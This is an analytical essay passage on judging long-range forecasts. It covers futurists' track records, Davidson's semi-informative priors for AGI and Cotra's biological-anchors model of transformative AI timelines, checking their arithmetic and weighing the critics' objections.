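The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990. His business partner Peter Diamandis put his success rate at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and including another 12 that were off by a year or two. Dan Luu, a programmer, graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and in 2022 published a rate of 7%, or 4 of 59. Adding three borderline cases would make it 7 of 62, or 11%. Luu graded each prediction as written, gave no credit for near misses, and excluded statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could make them false. By the same method, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

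Karnofsky reached a more favorable verdict the same year in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had the research group Arb collect predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and looked at those reaching 30 or more years ahead. He picked these three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he says he did not run the exercise on anyone else and then discard the results. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists rather than choosing his own, but he took his examples of good predictors from memory, and he admits that this could introduce bias.

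Karnofsky calculated hit rates after leaving out every prediction that Arb's graders had called ambiguous or a near miss. Here are the same counts under two other rules.

| Author | Right / wrong / unclear or near miss | Unclear left out | Unclear counted as wrong | Unclear counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
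| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

The effect is larger on small samples. Among Asimov's hardest dated predictions about technology, five were right, one was wrong and four were unclear, so his score is 83% if the unclear ones are left out and 50% if they count as wrong. The grades are also open to dispute. Luu found that Arb had counted a statement that something "may well" happen as a correct prediction. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that the graders were too harsh on Heinlein, who wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". They marked him wrong, although a person orbited the Earth in 1961. Perhaps they thought he meant travel for ordinary passengers.

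Evaluators must also choose how to combine grades from several people. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky took 12% of them to be true, but Luu pointed out that this was the share of all grades cast, which differs from the share of predictions because volunteers skipped many of them. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* gives a recount in which three predictions have an average grade below 1.5, six have a median of 1, eight have an average below 2, and fourteen have 1 as their most common grade. The share of predictions counted as true therefore ranges from 3% to 13%, depending on how the grades are combined. The prediction that cochlear implants would be "very effective" and widely used has a most common grade of 1 but an average of about 2.5, so the graders evidently understood the words differently.

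No method of counting makes most of these 105 predictions true, and Karnofsky himself notes that the false and weakly false grades outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. The dispute is mainly about what success rate is respectable, which depends on how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by waiting for people to make rash claims and betting against them. Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil*, thought that even 30% true would be far better than chance, because the predictions weren't yes-or-no questions. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

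Forecasts should be judged on their stated confidence as well as their hit rate. Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found that about 45% of the forecasts in a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were accurate. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser read them as claims made with 90–95% confidence and judged the writers grossly overconfident, whereas Karnofsky finds 45% respectable and treats overconfidence as a separate fault. Both judgments can be right. A forecaster who says 90% and is right 45% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the score of about 0.25 she would get by saying either 45% or 50% every time.

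*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. People who say "about twenty years" in different decades can't all be right about the same event, so the interval probably partly reflects what feels natural to say. This is a reason to doubt how people arrived at their dates, but it doesn't show that any particular date still in the future is wrong.

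### What this supports for a forecast about 2100

A forecast published in 2026 about 2100 reaches 74 years ahead, roughly three times as far as the longest forecasts that Tetlock scored. His results refute the claim that nobody can say anything useful about world politics beyond five or ten years. A critic who wants to dismiss the 2100 forecast because of its distance therefore has to argue that AI is harder to foresee than nuclear proliferation. That argument looks strong, because proliferation involved a known technology and a few likely countries.

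The forecasters' expertise is not enough to defend the forecast. At 25 years, neither border specialists nor generalists did much better than the base rate. In Tetlock's data, specialists who had an early lead kept it, so a record on AI questions that resolve within a few years is relevant evidence, but it would not justify much precision. If a simple base rate gives 15% and an expert gives 25%, the 25-year record gives no evidence that the expert's ten-point adjustment improves accuracy at 74 years.

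Tetlock's data can't show whether anyone can correctly estimate a risk between 0 and 10%, because his forecasters couldn't enter any value between them. The forecasts of human extinction by 2100 in the first section ranged from 0.4% to 7%, and his forecasters would have had to enter the lowest as 0 and the highest as 10%.

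## A probability for 2100 from reference classes: Davidson's 2021 report

A forecaster who doesn't trust any detailed account of how AI will develop can still ask how long ambitious research projects usually take. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied that question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI might transform the economy before it can do all of that, so the probability of transformative AI by a given date could be higher than his probability of AGI by that date.

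Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year she learns how much effort people have put into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by some later year, and meant the answer as a starting point for people who know more than she does.

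### The formula

The simplest answer comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen on each of N days. He assumed that the chance of sunrise is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1) / (N + 2), as if she had seen two more days, one with a sunrise and one without.

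If each year of AI research is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021. Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, and is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, f, the chance of success in the first year. The forecaster keeps Laplace's one imaginary success and adds enough imaginary failures to make the proportion of successes f. For f = 1/300, that means one success and 299 failures.

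1. After n real failures there is one success in 1/f + n observations, so the next year succeeds with probability 1 / (1/f + n).
2. The next year fails with probability (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n).
3. The chance that the next m years all fail is the product of m such fractions, with n rising by one each time. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + m − 1).
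4. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

P = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

With n = 64, m is 16 for a forecast to 2036 and 80 for one to 2100. For f = 1/100, the probability for 2100 is 80 / (100 + 64 + 80 − 1) = 80/243, or 33%.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% |

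These results match every figure Davidson gives for the same inputs, including the whole 2036 column and the 33%. His headline forecast, which averages several versions of the model, is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

At f = 1/300, the 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that this record alone can't justify a probability much below 5% by 2036. On this model, someone who gives a much lower probability must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

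### Choosing f

Davidson took f from four reference classes. The last column below applies the formula to each value.

| Reference class | Value of f | Davidson's view of it | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | most informative | above 2.5%; 18%; 41% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative | below 29% |
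| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | weakly informative | below 33% or 18% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative | 26% |

For the most informative class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he made the cautious estimate much lower than the median suggests. He judged that a serious field has about a 25% chance of reaching such a goal within 100 years, which corresponds to f = 1/300. The conjectures have the best data, since the research group AI Impacts found that about one in 170 open conjectures is resolved each year. But Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

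Davidson's preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three either way gives a probability between 8% and 33% by 2100.

### The start date, the trials and the weights

The start date matters less than f. Davidson considered 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. At f = 1/300, the formula then gives 20% by 2100 instead of 18%. He also considered 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. If each year counts in proportion to technological progress, which was very slow in ancient times, the whole period before 1956 adds only 139 trials, and the formula gives 14% by 2100. Counting every year equally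 would lower the 2036 figure to about 0.2%.

Davidson also tried defining trials by research effort instead of time. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. He took AI research to be growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year contains roughly as many trials as two and a half years at the average rate. With n = 159 and m = 40, the formula gives 8% by 2036, about double the original 4.2%. Davidson assumed that growth would fall back to 4.3% after 2036, which gives a probability of roughly 20% by 2100, compared with 18% when trials are calendar years.

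In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI training run. This gives a 15% probability by 2036, because Davidson expected computing to get much cheaper and developers to spend much more on it. It needs extra assumptions about how computing power compares with research effort, or about how much computation the brain and evolution used.

The forecaster also chooses, less visibly, how firmly to hold her initial estimate. Davidson measures this by the number of imaginary successes and accepts anything from 0.5 to 1. At f = 1/100, if the number is 0.5 instead of 1, the probability by 2036 falls from 8.9% to 6.4%, and the probability by 2100 falls from 33% to 23%.

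For the central forecast, he gave 30% each to calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then used Bayes' rule to shift weight away from versions that had given AGI a high probability of arriving before 2020. Versions with higher values of f lose more weight in this update. Suppose a forecaster initially gives 20% to AGI being impossible and the other 80% to a version with f = 1/10. The failure to build AGI by 2020 raises her probability that it is impossible to 67%, and her probability of AGI by 2036 ends up lower than if she had chosen f = 1/100.

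### A search in the open

Davidson's report makes its alternatives unusually easy to examine. Readers can see how the result changes with each input, enter their own values in an online tool, and reproduce the simpler figures by hand. They can also check the effect of averaging over values of f. If 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000 start with equal weights, the weights become 26%, 35% and 40% after the 64 failures, and the average forecast for 2100 is 17%. Changing the start date or the type of trial does not dramatically change the result for 2100, which depends mostly on f.

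The choice of f is still subjective, despite the disclosure. Davidson says he set the final weights "using intuition" and sometimes adjusted inputs because of the probabilities they produced. Such adjustments are a sensible way to make beliefs consistent, but they mean that the 20% partly reflects what he already found plausible.

Davidson chose the four reference classes because he could get a number from them, and says they aren't necessarily the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time between conceiving a technology, such as flight, and achieving it. He lists these but doesn't work out what they imply for f. Including the ancient ambitions would probably have lowered f.

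He also knew in 2021 that nobody had built AGI. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post where he answered readers' questions, he accepted that this knowledge may have influenced his range for f. If it did, he counted the same failures twice, once in choosing f and again in updating, and his forecast is too low.

Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and testing whether his method would have been well calibrated on them. Readers could have asked for this test on the day of publication, but he left it for future work. Without it, they know how the forecast responds to its inputs but not whether forecasts made this way tend to be right.

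### What critics object to

Some writers deny that AI has any useful reference class. Others accept the classes but object that research is unlike a series of lottery draws with a fixed chance of winning. They argue that AGI probably requires many advances that build on each other, so it could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson discussed this objection at length in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

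His main answer is that a more realistic model gives similar results once a few decades have passed. He tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success within the first 100 years the same. At f = 1/300, requiring two achievements raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The probability rises because success in the early years becomes less likely, which leaves more of the probability for later.

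This answer holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements remain. If she knows that three independent ones are missing and applies Laplace's generous rule to each, her probability by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%. Critics who think AI lacks several separate abilities therefore have a strong reason to reject Davidson's figures, provided they are right and no single advance would supply all those abilities.

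A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, went further and argued that a "first trial" isn't clear-cut enough to have a sensible probability. The objection has some force because nobody can say what success in 1956 would have involved. But f also implies a forecast that people can debate. With one imaginary success, f = 1/300 means a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years of sustained research.

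Davidson also concedes that his method is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. His reference classes rely on terms such as "ambitious" and "high impact", which apply equally well to slightly easier or harder goals.

### Who bears the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. There he defined transformative AI as systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He used Davidson's report to answer people who find such forecasts too wild to believe.

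He thinks the "too wild" reaction usually rests on an implicit prior. For example, someone who claims that her startup will be the next Google has to overcome the fact that almost no startups are. For AI, he takes Davidson's central figures as one such prior: 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He describes these as lower than his own, "but not much lower", so he concludes that detailed evidence about AI doesn't have an enormous burden to overcome.

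To raise her probability for 2100 from 20% to two thirds, a forecaster needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 8. If she starts from the calendar-year model, she needs a factor of about 4 at f = 1/100, 9 at 1/300 and 27 at 1/1000. A sceptic who starts at 1% needs about 200. Much of the disagreement over the burden of proof is therefore about f, and Davidson's weak arguments can't settle it.

Karnofsky also considers other priors. World economic growth has been steady for two centuries, which counts against a sudden transformation, but he replies that growth accelerated over the longer run of history. To the objection that experts have always overhyped AI, he answers that the excessive optimism about human-level AI was concentrated between 1956 and 1973. He also warns against any rule that would lead people who lived in an extraordinary century to conclude that they didn't. This warning is a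 good reason not to start with a prior of zero, but it doesn't help in choosing between 5% and 35%.

Karnofsky discloses that he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which produced Davidson's report. Davidson chose 2036 partly so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10%. Nothing suggests that Davidson aimed for agreement, but he knew Karnofsky's estimate when he adjusted his inputs, so the closeness of his 8% to Karnofsky's 10% only weakly confirms either estimate.

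### The forecast in 2026

Davidson's model takes no account of progress that falls short of AGI. In the calendar-year version, a year of rapid advances without AGI lowers the forecast as much as a year of no advances. After five more years without AGI, n is 69 and m is 75, and the probability by 2100 at f = 1/300 falls from 18% to 17%. The effect is much larger for nearer dates, and Davidson calculated that his central figure for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

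People who have watched AI since 2021 have good reason to give more weight to evidence that Davidson's model leaves out. He said that readers who are confident in such evidence should rely less on his figures. In 2021, he thought this evidence pointed to lower probabilities for the next few years, because AI was far from matching people at tasks such as writing a novel or doing scientific research. That reason has weakened considerably now that AI systems write much of the software at leading companies and carry out parts of research projects under human direction. Davidson later built a model based on computing power.

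His inputs are also out of date. His conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and developers passed that figure more than a decade early. Faster spending doesn't necessarily raise the forecast. When a trial is defined as a 1% increase in computing power, a larger training run that fails to produce AGI adds failed trials, and the probability rises only if developers can keep scaling up.

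## A weighted average of rival hypotheses: Cotra's biological anchors

Davidson's imaginary forecaster knew how long people had been trying to build AGI, but not what methods they were using. His colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the method that worked best at the time, training ever larger neural networks on ever more data. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when a developer could afford that much. She defined a transformative model as one that speeds up world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

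Many people took their dates for transformative AI from Cotra's report. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a 2023 survey in which Cotra's report ranked behind only "inside view", meaning people's own reasoning about the subject, as a basis for these forecasts.

### How much computation

Cotra measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). She asked how many FLOP researchers would have needed if they had only the algorithms of 2020 and two to five years to experiment. Her main way of estimating this multiplies three quantities:

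training computation = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra assumed the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and set F ten times higher, because she expected artificial designs to be less efficient.

N is the number of training examples. Cotra estimated it from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network), based on how data requirements had grown with the size of earlier models. One version of this rule in her report, 1,700 × parameters^0.8, gives about 6.5 × 10^14 examples for a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

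H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience in one training example. It differs from METR's task horizon, which measures what a finished model can do. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately. But she suspected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection probably produced that ability by acting on whole lifetimes, so each example might have to cover months or years.

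If H is one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the product is 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. That is close to her median of 10^38 for this case. Training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

### Six anchors

She used three values of H and added three estimates that work differently, which makes six anchors, the largest at 10^41 FLOP. Summaries of the report often get the list wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, counts five anchors and puts the largest at 10^45 FLOP.

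| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model learns about as efficiently as a child, within a factor of 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with H of several years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H is about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | H is about one year | 10^38 | 15% |
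| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have ever performed | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds of animal history by 10^25 FLOP per second. The second figure is based on nematodes, which are tiny worms. Perhaps 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and each performs about 10,000 FLOP per second.

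She then accounted for the fact that nobody had yet trained a transformative model. The largest training run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and companies would have spent far more to produce something transformative. So she gave no probability to training requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and moved the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28. She counted this loss against both anchors when she set their weights, as in Bayesian model averaging, but did so by judgment.

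### How she chose the weights

Cotra worked mostly from cumulative probabilities. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough, and a 90% chance for the evolution anchor's amount or less. She had assigned 35% to the three anchors requiring the least compute and 30% to medium horizon, so subtraction gave 15% for long horizon and 10% for evolution. She wrote that these judgments depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person", and that she could see how someone might say a third instead of 80%.

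The six anchors are not fully independent. Five of them use the same estimate of the brain's computation, so an error in that estimate would shift all five. Cotra also chose the value of at least one anchor partly by comparing it with another. She believed researchers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations, which is a reason to lower the evolution anchor. She didn't lower it, partly because a reduction of several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, and she thought that would look strange.

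Cotra discloses all of this, so it was not an unreported search. But readers can see only the anchors she kept, all of which are biological. For requirements above the evolution anchor, she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

### From computation to a date

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra projected how much developers would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the main values. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost would double every 2.5 years on average, slowing as it neared 1% of GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Cotra also capped the total gain from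 algorithms, at a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor.

Anyone can roughly check what these values imply for the medium-horizon anchor.

1. In 2020 a dollar bought at best about 10^17 FLOP. By 2025 it buys four times as much, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26.
2. After 2025 spending and value for money each double every 2.5 years. By 2045 that makes 16 doublings, and developers can afford 2.6 × 10^31.
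3. Better algorithms reach their ceiling around 2040, so the requirement falls from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31.
4. The two lines cross in about 2045.

Her full model uses the weighted distribution instead of a single anchor, and it reaches 50% somewhat later, in about 2053. It gives 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She also published a conservative and an aggressive version. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

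When Cotra released the draft, she warned readers in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux" and said she had spent most of her effort on the structure.

### Whether the weights mattered

Alexander says that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, the medium-horizon anchor (a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days), barely changes the result. This is easy to confirm for the median. Adding up the weights, starting with the anchor that needs the least computation, gives 5%, 25%, 35% and 65%, so the median falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. Moving 20 points from that anchor to the short-horizon one would shift the median to the genome anchor, which needs a tenth of the computation. At the growth rates Cotra expected, the median would then come two or three years earlier.

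The weights on the anchors that require the least compute matter more for the chance of an early arrival. On the rough inputs above, developers can afford about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2036, when the medium-horizon anchor still requires about 10^32. Most of the 18% by 2036 therefore comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. A forecaster who dropped both would lose most of that probability, which a grant-maker deciding what to fund in 2021 would have cared about most. Her median would also come later, because the other weights add up to 75%, and half of that, 37.5%, falls near the upper end of the medium-horizon anchor instead of its middle.

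Other changes move the median further. If a forecaster puts only a third of the probability on the long-horizon anchor or anything requiring less compute, which Cotra thought defensible, the median compute requirement rises above 10^38. For the median date to be 2030, the median requirement must be about 2 × 10^29, five orders of magnitude below hers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, said he got a median of about 2030 by changing only her compute requirements, replacing them with ones he found reasonable.

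The evolution anchor attracted the most ridicule, but it carries only 10% of the weight and has very little influence on the median. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated an upper limit differently, by converting the solar energy that reached the Earth into computation at the efficiency of a human body. They got 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure, and using their estimate instead would hardly change the median.

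### Is averaging guesses sound?

In 2026 the retrospective revived an argument about whether people can learn anything about an unknown quantity by averaging guesses about it. Supporters compared the method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies rough guesses to estimate an unfamiliar number. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. Critics replied that this works only if every guess is roughly right. A guess that is wrong by a factor of a million ruins the product, and they saw no reason to think that counting worms helps estimate how hard it is to build AI.

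Alexander defends the average by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave the plausible one in the middle, although he allows that this may have been luck. I think the critics are right that the cancelling proves nothing, because Cotra arranged for the extreme anchors to sit on either side of her favourite when she chose the weights. This doesn't settle whether 3 × 10^34 is close to the truth, and nobody has yet trained a model with enough computation to find out.

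The method of averaging matters too. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that the economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach. Cotra mixed the anchors, which makes sense if one of them is right and she doesn't know which. If they were independent measurements of the same quantity, the standard method would be to weight each by its precision, which would give a much narrower result. Suppose two estimates put the exponent at 31 and 38, each with a standard deviation of 2.5. Both methods give a mean of 34.5, but the standard deviation is 4.3 for the mixture and 1.8 for the precision-weighted estimate. Her anchors contradict one another, so the mixture was the more honest choice. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.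 The comment also expresses doubt that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

Another complaint was that a model that can give either 2030 or 2050 only makes its user's intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo answered that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Both effects are probably real, and nobody can separate them from a finished forecast alone.

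### The number that was wrong

Cotra's forecast has not resolved, so the claim that it went wrong rests on errors in her inputs and on newer forecasts. The worst error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time thinking about this than about any of the other three main parts of her model.

Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off the boom in neural networks. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. They also reported halving every 13 months for software that solves a standard type of optimisation problem. Paul Christiano told her that an older study of six fields was consistent with halving times anywhere from 13 to 36 months.

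She then assumed slower progress than the main study had found. Researchers had worked directly on the study's benchmarks, and she reasoned that they could not do the same for a transformative task that no model had yet performed. Her argument was sensible, but later research suggested that progress was faster than the study had found. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

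Alexander takes his growth figures from John Crox, who in 2025 compared the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. On Epoch's data, the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved 3.0-fold, for a combined 10.7-fold a year (the figures are rounded). Cotra put algorithmic improvement at about 30% a year. The combined rate agrees fairly well with earlier work cited by Hadshar, in which the computation in training runs doubled about every six months and the computation required halved every nine, which together make about 10-fold a year.

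Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected a total growth factor of 3.6 a year, the same as Epoch's data give for computation alone. But the inputs that Hadshar lists multiply to only 2.1 to 2.5 a year from 2025 onwards. A figure near 3.6 fits the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to more than double annually.

The difference is large over a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor. Starting from 2020, developers cross it in about 22 years (2042) at a growth factor of 3.6 a year, about 12 years (2032) at 10.7, and about 30 years (2050) at 2.5. Her median therefore depended on slow growth after 2025 as well as on slow algorithmic progress. The 2032 date also has a weakness, because developers can't keep multiplying their computation by 3.6 every year once the largest runs take up a noticeable share of the economy.

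### Davidson's model and its report card

Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. In the version on Open Philanthropy's website, he kept the premise that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and treated better software as reducing that amount. He added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI. Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

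Crox then put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Changing the growth rates moved the date by 13 years, more than the 10-year shift from Davidson's feedback loop. The result supports the claim that these models' dates depend mainly on growth rates. It can't confirm the least certain input, the required amount of computation, because the new data don't address it.

### What the critics said at the time

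Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, thought the method could not work. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a change of technique that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier article, relays his challenge to play professional-level Go using only 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to work out how to train deep networks, and the extra computation would not have made up for the missing ideas.

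He also argued that a median in the 2050s was too late. Either existing methods would produce transformative AI sooner, or someone would probably find better methods before the 2050s.

Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that the change of technique he predicted has not come, since progress has stayed smooth and measurable. Other writers disagree, citing test-time compute (letting a model reason longer before it answers), which took off in 2024. They say it accounts for much of the recent speed-up and is the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Defenders of the report answer that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person and does not change the training trend. Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training, so it could not represent the gain from longer reasoning.

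Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful, as he explained in his Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Read as a bound, the argument is that transformative AI should not take much longer than it takes for enormous amounts of computation to become affordable. The data since 2020 don't undermine that claim. But Cotra's report also gave an 8% chance by 2030, and reading the argument as a bound doesn't help someone who treated that number as a probability.

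The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model depended largely on the assumption that Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computing, would continue. Alexander replies that a forecast may reasonably assume such things, and that AI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. This second point turned out to be the most accurate of the criticisms.

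Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it treated the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed values. His own version gave a median of 2036.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the 2020 model had given about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, close to her overall view at the time. She moved the median to 2040, partly because of hardware. Hadshar records that newer chips were two to three times better than the one she had used, that large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and that developers were using half of a chip's capacity where she had assumed a third. Together these corrections make computation 6 to 13 times cheaper.

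### What a check in 2020 would have found

A sensitivity analysis changes one or more of a model's inputs and records how much the answer changes. Cotra encouraged this informally by publishing a spreadsheet that readers could adjust. The small formal version below applies the rough calculation above to the medium-horizon anchor and varies only the assumptions about algorithms. The dates are the years in which the requirement becomes affordable.

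| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | With her ceiling of 1,000-fold | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months (slowest figure she cited) | 2047 | 2047 |
| 24 months (her assumption) | 2045 | 2043 |
| 13 months (fastest figure she cited) | 2045 | 2038 |
| 7.6 months (3.0-fold a year, Epoch's data) | 2045 | 2033 |

With the ceiling in place, faster algorithmic progress has almost no effect on the forecast, because it only reaches the same limit sooner. Varying the halving time alone would suggest that it hardly matters. To find the problem, one must also vary the ceiling, which Cotra chose by judgment, as she did the rate. Alexander's explanation that one badly estimated parameter ruined the forecast is therefore slightly too simple for her version of the model.

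Using distributions instead of fixed values would have caught part of the error. A distribution wide enough to cover her own sources would have included a halving time of 13 months, which brings the date forward by about five years if the ceiling is also uncertain. It would have somewhat raised the 8% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and shown her that algorithms deserved more research. It would not have included a halving time of 7.6 months, because nothing she cited suggested progress that fast.

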